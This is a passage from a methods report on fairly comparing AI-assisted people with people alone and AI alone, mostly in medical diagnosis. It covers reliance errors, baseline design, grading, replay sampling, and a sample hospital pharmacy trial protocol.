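| They make less effort | Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, small effect | Dell'Acqua's recruiters | Perhaps, through weaker first answers |
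| They fear blame | None | Yang and colleagues | Unlikely, there were no patients |

### Why reducing one error can increase the other

If people can't tell good advice from bad, persuading them to accept more of it raises both the uptake rate and the harmful switch rate. Suppose the insurer tells its assessors to trust the tool more, and they now accept 36 of the 48 right answers they would have missed, up from 18, but also 12 of the 18 wrong answers that contradict them, up from 6. Over-reliance has doubled, yet their score rises from 152 to 164 because the tool's good advice outnumbers its bad advice. If they accepted all of its advice, they would score 170, the same as the tool.

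People can beat the AI only by being more selective about which of its answers they accept. If they accepted 40 of the 48 right answers and still only 6 of the 18 wrong ones, they would score 174.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) measured both errors, following the AI when it is wrong and not following it when it is right, as raters checked the accuracy of statements with several kinds of AI help. Showing the AI's full output led raters to follow it when it was wrong. Showing two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts seemed to reduce this, but raters then did no better than unaided raters when the AI was right. Showing only search results also neither helped nor hurt, and raters may have ignored both of these kinds of help. With every kind of help, some raters still answered wrongly when the AI was right.

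In *AI, Take the Wheel*, strong teams tended to under-rely on the AIs and weak teams to over-rely, while middling teams had the best balance. A general instruction to accept more of the AI's advice would therefore help the strong teams and harm the weak ones.

Xu and colleagues tried to improve selection by showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where they were wrong. People therefore accepted more good advice without measurably accepting more bad advice, but they didn't get better at catching the model's mistakes. Their 0.6-point lead over the model came from a test set of only 122 questions.

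By contrast, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers using an AI assistant generally did better than both unassisted reviewers and the assistant alone. They were reviewing requests for default judgments, which a court can grant when the person being sued doesn't respond. The reviewers followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its right recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

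The AI's confidence, if it is informative, can help people choose when to rely on the AI. In the fact-checking experiment, letting GPT-4o decide the statements it was confident about and people decide the rest raised the predicted accuracy from 73.5% to 75.1%. The results of a second experiment closely matched the predictions. People did almost as well on their share without seeing GPT-4o's probability, so most of the gain came from dividing the work. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the best arrangement would barely beat the model alone. A better AI leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct, so P shrinks.

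In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training people to combine pieces of evidence, or training AI tools to focus on what people tend to miss. The second approach would make people and the AI less likely to struggle with the same cases, so combining their judgments would help more.

### How much of the gap comes from the AI-alone score

All of these explanations assume that people saw advice as good as the AI-alone score implies. If they saw something worse, part of the gap arose before they made any decision. Write A′ for the score of the advice that people actually saw. The gap then splits in two:

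A − T = (A − A′) + (A′ − T)

A − A′ comes from differences between how the researchers and the participants used the AI. Only A′ − T measures what people did with the advice. In the nephrology trial, A and A′ should be equal because the participants saw suggestions that the researchers had generated in advance. When people described symptoms to GPT-4o, it mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, compared with 94.7% when it was given the full case. This 29-point drop occurred before the participants chose an answer.

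In Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, it is hardest to tell how much of the gap came from physicians getting worse answers from the AI and how much from not using good ones, because the physicians never saw the answers that earned GPT-4 its 92%. On the same cases, Everett and colleagues' model had a median score of 89.5% when physicians pasted in the vignette, so pasting in a case can produce an answer nearly as good as the researchers' own. But that model had standing instructions written for the task, while the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial had ordinary ChatGPT. Siden and colleagues had the chat logs from that trial but did not score the chatbot's replies, so we don't know how many points the physicians could have gained by copying them.

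## How to build a fair AI-alone condition

An AI-alone score can answer three different questions about a model, and each calls for a different prompt, input and model version.

| Score | Question | Prompt | Input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | What would happen if the organisation removed the person? | The one the organisation would install | Whatever would reach the system with nobody there to prepare it | The version the organisation would run |
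| Advice score | How good was the advice people received? | Whatever participants typed, or the fixed prompt behind the advice they saw | Whatever reached the model during the study | The version participants used |
| Capability score | What can the model do at its best? | The best that skilled people can write | All the relevant information, well organised | The strongest available, with useful tools |

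In Bean and colleagues' study of the public, GPT-4o's score on the doctors' full cases was a capability score. The share of conversations in which it mentioned a relevant condition is close to an advice score. A company shouldn't expect a symptom checker used without a doctor to match the capability score.

### The information and who prepared it

A model that receives a case written up by clinicians will probably score higher than it would with no clinician involved. Withholding information the system would have in practice, such as earlier scans, makes the AI-alone score too low.

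One way to treat both sides equally is to give them the same records, as Brodeur and colleagues did with 76 emergency patients. At three points in each patient's stay, o1, GPT-4o and two physicians each listed up to five diagnoses, using only the text available at that point. At the second point, after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, o1 listed the correct or a very close diagnosis in 72.4% of cases, compared with 61.8% and 52.6% for the two physicians.

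This comparison fairly tests who reasons better from a record, but it doesn't measure how well the AI would do in a doctor's place. Hospital staff had written the records, and a treating doctor would also have examined the patient. The two physicians specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thinks the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*.

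The emergency test also had no assisted condition, so we can't tell whether a doctor who saw o1's list would have done better or worse than o1 alone.

Another approach is to make both the physicians and the AI ask for the information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) did this to test Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into written exercises. A physician or AI starts with a summary of two or three sentences, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the physician or AI asks for.

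Many requests were for findings that the published case didn't mention. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available", but this hinted that the request was off track, so the researchers had it make up a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

This comes closer to a replacement score, because nobody selects the important findings in advance. But the Gatekeeper describes examination findings in clinical language, as if a clinician had already examined the patient. The format may also favour the AI, since doctors normally learn a lot by looking at and talking to patients.

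### The prompt, the model and the settings

A hasty prompt makes an AI look weaker than it is, and a prompt refined on the test cases makes it look stronger. MAI-DxO is largely a set of prompts that have one model play five doctors, who list likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check for mistakes. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version of the MAI-DxO study, which used newer models than the 2025 preprint, on 22 October 2026.

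The prompts made a large difference on some cases and none on others. *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* (UA.News) reports that GPT-5 diagnosed 78.9% of the journal cases correctly with a short, plain prompt, and that MAI-DxO added about four points. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.5 rose from 72% to almost 87%. On a second set of cases, from emergency departments, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% either way.

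GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 with the plain prompt but better with MAI-DxO. Its AI-alone score on the journal cases could be 72% or 87% depending on the setup. That 15-point gap is nearly as large as the 16-point gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians using it in Goh and colleagues' trial.

For a replacement score, the prompt should come from whoever would write it in practice, with the effort they would normally put in. For a capability score, skilled people should write it with plenty of time. In both cases, the writers should refine the prompt on separate practice cases and then leave it unchanged for the test. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest journal cases hidden during development. For the emergency set, the team used 163 of 488 records for development and scored the system on the other 325, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). A score on all 304 journal cases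 is a weaker test, because the developers had access to the other 248.

Companies often update a model without changing the product's name, so researchers should record the exact version and run the AI-alone cases in the same weeks as the participants work. They should also record whether the model could search the web or use other tools, and how long it could reason. If the AI-alone arm has better tools than the AI that participants used, it looks as if participants failed to use good advice, when in fact they never saw it.

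### Runs, thresholds and unusable answers

Language models can answer the same case differently each time, so researchers often run each case several times. Users usually get a single answer, and averaging the scores of the runs estimates how well that answer would do. Taking the majority answer instead tests a system that asks the model repeatedly, so it is fair only if the organisation would do the same. Keeping the best run is never fair, because choosing it requires knowing the right answer.

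Running a model more times on each case can't make up for having too few cases. Suppose its scores have a standard deviation of 12 points between cases and 8 points between runs of the same case. With six cases and one run each, the average score has a standard error of 5.9 points. A hundred runs per case reduce that only to 4.9, but 30 cases with one run each reduce it to 2.6. The analysis should also treat the runs as attempts by a single participant, as Goh and colleagues did, or the confidence interval will be too narrow.

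An image classifier gives probabilities, so researchers have to choose the threshold above which a result counts as a "yes". This choice can determine which arm performs best. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition.

| | Cases caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost if a miss is as bad as five false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 80 | 60 | 92% | 160 |
| AI with a 50% threshold | 60 | 20 | 94% | 220 |
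| AI with a 20% threshold | 90 | 90 | 90% | 140 |

At the 50% threshold, the AI is more accurate than the doctors but does more harm. At the 20% threshold, it is less accurate but does less harm. Choosing the threshold that works best on the test cases gives the AI an unfair advantage, while using a default that the developer set for different patients may understate its performance. Researchers can instead choose the threshold on practice cases, based on how much each kind of error matters to the organisation, or avoid thresholds by scoring the probabilities directly, as Khosravi and Huo did.

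Models also refuse some requests or give answers in a form nobody can score. If a model refuses 10 of 100 cases and gets 72 of the rest right, its score is 80% if the refusals are left out and 72% if they count as wrong. Leaving them out nearly always overstates the AI's performance, since the refused cases still need an answer. For a replacement score, researchers should handle these cases as the organisation would. If it would pass them to a person, the score should include that person's answers and time. For a capability score, researchers can rephrase the request, but they should report it.

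### Test cases in the training data

A model's training data may include a published test case and its answer, which would make its score too high. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this with 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The answers from o1-preview included the right diagnosis for 79.8% of cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of later ones.

They found no significant difference, but their percentages imply only 34 later cases and 109 earlier ones. The 6-point drop therefore has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the result is compatible with either no memorisation or a good deal of it.

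Nori and colleagues chose the newest cases for their hidden test set partly because many were published after the models' training data ended. This protection weakens as newer models are released. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so its training data could include all 304 journal cases, which date from 2017 to 2025. Unpublished cases and real cases from the past few weeks are safer.

### Grading

Hiding the source of an answer works only if graders can't recognise the AI's style. Brodeur and colleagues asked the two graders in the emergency test to guess whether each list came from a person or an AI. One grader chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%, and the researchers concluded that the blinding had worked.

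However, the first grader correctly guessed the source of 15.2% of the lists. If that is a share of all the lists, this grader made a guess for 16.4% of them and was nearly always right. Some lists must have been recognisable, and a grader who prefers one source could have scored those differently.

Giving people and the AI the same answer form and length limit hides some of the clues to who wrote each answer. It also reduces the advantage the AI usually has under rubrics that reward longer answers. The emergency test's limit of five diagnoses served this purpose, as did scoring only the model's first three items in Everett and colleagues' trial.

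The definition of a correct answer matters just as much. On the 143 journal cases, o1-preview's first diagnosis was correct 52% of the time, and its list included the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time. Also counting lists that were very close or helpful raised the figure to 97.9%. A study would be unfair to the doctors if it accepted any diagnosis on the model's list but only a doctor's single best guess.

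A rubric can also measure how well someone writes up a case more than how well they would treat the patient. Brodeur and colleagues scored answers to 20 teaching cases on a scale for documenting clinical reasoning. The model o1-preview got full marks for 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for fully trained physicians. The researchers also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor has to consider. There o1-preview was not significantly ahead of the physicians, but the comparison had only about 18 answers per group and could have missed a real difference.

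When a language model does the grading, researchers need to check its marks on both human and AI answers. Nori and colleagues used o3 both as the judge and to run the version of MAI-DxO behind their main results. Physicians regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 from human participants. They disagreed with the judge on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. This is little sign of favouritism, but five disagreements are too few to show much.

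The reference answers can be wrong too. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews. If those 71 are typical, nearly a fifth of the unreviewed diagnoses may need correcting. Such errors usually lower every arm's score, but they help any arm that tends to make the same mistakes as the record.

### Choosing a model afterwards, and counting its cost

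Reporting only the model with the best test score makes the AI-alone score too high, just as taking the better of two measured baselines does. If five models all have a true accuracy of 80% and their chance errors are independent, the best score among them on 100 cases will average about 85%. Nori and colleagues tested 15 models with the plain prompt, as well as several versions of MAI-DxO. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing one model using practice cases and scoring only that model on the test cases.

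Cost can also change the comparison. In the preprint, MAI-DxO with o3 was right 79.9% of the time when its tests and visits cost an estimated $2,397 per case, and 85.5% when they cost $7,184. The physicians' cases cost $2,963 on average, so 79.9% is the fair figure for the AI if both sides have a similar budget. These estimates leave out the price of running the model. A replacement score should include that price and the time staff spend on the model's mistakes.

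### The same checks for the human-alone condition

A weak human baseline makes the AI look better, just as a generous prompt does. The 2025 preprint on MAI-DxO reported 20% accuracy for physicians, but Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the study had restricted the physicians' access to textbooks and other resources they would normally use.

The peer-reviewed version of the MAI-DxO study let physicians use textbooks and the internet, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that they got 36.1% of the journal cases right, against 83.2% for MAI-DxO. Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*, which cites Reuters, puts the physicians' score without these resources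 at about 22%. On those figures, the resources cut the AI's lead from about 61 points to 47. On the emergency cases, physicians scored 46.8% and MAI-DxO scored 80.3%.

The comparison still omits the specialists and medical teams who, according to UA.News, usually review cases this complex. The physicians were generalists working individually. They are a fair baseline for a clinic with no specialist to call, but probably too weak a baseline for a hospital that would refer the patient, so the AI's lead there could be much smaller.

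Internet access is also a risk, because a physician could search for an unusual set of symptoms and find the published case with its answer. The physicians' score of 36.1% suggests that few did. Researchers can forbid such searches and check the browsing history.

Pay and time also affect the comparison. Goh and colleagues paid physicians up to $200 for completing the study, with nothing extra for higher scores. People may also run out of time, while a model answers every case. Everett and colleagues left out 38 unfinished cases. If people tend to abandon the hardest cases, scoring only the finished ones makes them look better than they are. Showing each person the cases in a random order, as Goh and colleagues did, makes this distortion less likely.

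### Scoring the AI from what users saw

The advice score comes from the study's own logs. When everyone sees a fixed suggestion, researchers can simply grade that suggestion. Conversations take more work:

1. Save every reply, with its time, the model version and everything the model had received by then.
2. Decide in advance which reply counts as the advice. The last diagnosis the model favoured before the person answered is a reasonable choice. Counting any diagnosis it mentioned makes the score too high.
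3. Have someone who doesn't know the right answer copy that advice into the answer form the participants used.
4. Mix these forms with the participants' own and grade them together.
5. Give each person's work on each case equal weight, so that long conversations don't count more than short ones.

Sometimes the model gives no diagnosis because the person asked only a narrow question. Leaving those cases out would make the advice look better than it was, so they should count as cases where the model gave no correct advice. Researchers can report separately how often this happened.

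A logged reply may also contain the user's own ideas, because a model can shift toward an answer it has been given, as Everett and colleagues' model did. Such a reply still shows what advice the person received, but it can't serve as the AI-alone result. In the same trial, six of the 70 participants didn't always follow the procedure, for example by failing to start a new conversation for each case. Text from an earlier case can affect the next answer, so the logs need checking before grading.

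### Replaying a sample of real work

To recover the baselines that an organisation can't see once it uses AI, Khosravi and Huo propose replaying some finished tasks with the human alone or the AI alone. A random sample would do, but they designed a method to get more evidence from the same budget:

1. Run all three conditions on a small set of tasks, called a pilot.
2. Use the pilot to predict how the human alone or the AI alone would do on a task, based on information the organisation already records, such as how many software tests failed.
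3. Give every other task two probabilities, one for a human replay and one for an AI replay. Raise the probability where the prediction is poor and for the comparison that is harder to settle. Lower it where a replay is expensive.
4. Decide by chance which tasks to replay, and record the probabilities.
5. Keep the joint workflow only if it clearly beats both baselines, using the two confidence bounds described earlier.

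Within one comparison, the probability that a task gets a replay is inversely proportional to the square root of the replay's cost, up to a limit of 1. Below that limit, a task whose replay costs four times as much is half as likely to get one.

To estimate the gain over the AI alone, the method gives each task a score:

T − m − (R/q) × (Y − m)

Here T is the joint result, m is the predicted result for the AI alone, and q is the probability of a replay. R is 1 if the replay took place and 0 if not, and Y is the replay's result. Suppose a person with the AI got a task right (T = 1), the prediction for the AI alone was 0.8 (m = 0.8), and the task had a 20% chance of a replay (q = 0.2). Without a replay, the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If there is a replay and the AI gets the task right, the score is 0.2 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.8. If the AI gets it wrong, the score is 0.2 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.2.

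Individual scores look strange, but their average is correct. If the AI would have got the task right, the joint workflow gained nothing, and the average score is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0. If the AI would have got it wrong, the gain is 1, and the average score is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 1. A poor prediction makes the scores noisier but does not bias their average.

In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, the new method detected a truly better joint workflow 77.1% of the time. Neyman allocation, a standard approach that spends more where results are uncertain, detected it 65.1% of the time at the same cost. When the comparisons were about equally hard, the new method detected it 39.1% of the time and Neyman allocation 44.4%. An organisation that doesn't expect one comparison to be clearly harder should probably use Neyman allocation.

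The calculation can't correct for a badly run replay. Someone who has already done a task with the AI's help knows too much to redo it alone, so a colleague should do it. Staff who have relied on the tool for a year may do worse without it than they did before they had it. If the organisation is deciding whether to replace staff with the AI, the AI replay should use the version the organisation would keep. Some outcomes stay unknown after any replay, such as what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

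### A worked protocol for one trial

Imagine a hospital whose pharmacists check each patient's prescriptions before the patient goes home. It has a language model that reads the patient's record and lists suspected errors. The hospital wants to know whether to use the model alongside the pharmacists, instead of them, or not at all.

1. **Question.** The hospital might really replace the pharmacists' check, so the replacement score is the main AI-alone result.
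2. **Cases.** Researchers draw 600 prescriptions at random from the past two months, all newer than the model's training data. They use 200 for practice and 400 for the test. A trial run of all three conditions on the practice cases shows whether 400 are enough, allowing for differences between pharmacists.
3. **Information.** The pharmacists and the model get each record as it stood at the time, gaps included. Pharmacists normally phone the ward about unclear entries, so a nurse with the full chart answers written questions from both under the same rules.
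4. **Prompt.** The staff who would maintain the system write the prompt, using only the practice cases. They then fix it for the whole trial.
5. **Model.** The researchers use one recorded version throughout, with access to the drug reference that the pharmacists use.
6. **Runs.** The model answers each test case once, as it would in practice. The researchers run 50 of the cases five times to see how much its answers vary.
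7. **Threshold.** The hospital decides that missing a serious error is as bad as ten false alarms. The researchers choose the cut-off that works best on the practice cases and use the same weights to score everyone.
8. **Unusable answers.** The system tries once more and then counts the case as wrong. A second score shows the result if a pharmacist takes over those cases.
9. **People.** Chance assigns 20 pharmacists to work with the model and 20 without it. Each checks 20 test cases, so every case gets one answer in each group. Everyone has an hour's practice, their usual reference works, a realistic amount of time and a bonus for accuracy.
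10. **Reference answers.** Three senior pharmacists outside the trial agree on the right answers before seeing anyone else's. They can use what happened to the patient later.
11. **Grading.** Everyone fills in the same form, with space for three problems of up to 20 words each. The graders don't know the source of an answer, and they guess it afterwards.
12. **Advice and capability.** The researchers also grade what the assisted pharmacists saw on their screens. A separate team then tries better prompts and stronger models on the practice cases, and runs its best choice once on the test cases.
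13. **Cost.** The researchers record the pharmacists' time, the price of running the model and the time doctors spend on false alarms.
14. **Decision.** The hospital keeps pharmacists and the model together only if they beat both alternatives by a margin it set before the trial. If it does keep them, it replays a sample of prescriptions every six months, because the model and the pharmacists' habits may change.

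The trial report should include:

- which of the three questions each AI-alone score answers
- the full prompt, who wrote it, and which cases they practised on
- the model version, tools, settings and dates
- what information the people and the AI each had, and who prepared it
- the number of runs and how the analysis combined them
- the number of refusals and unusable answers, and how the researchers counted them
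- the threshold, the rubric, the length limits and how well graders guessed the source
- every model the researchers tried, including those that did badly
- who the human participants were, and what resources, time, training and pay they had
- the difference between the assisted people and the AI alone, with a confidence interval
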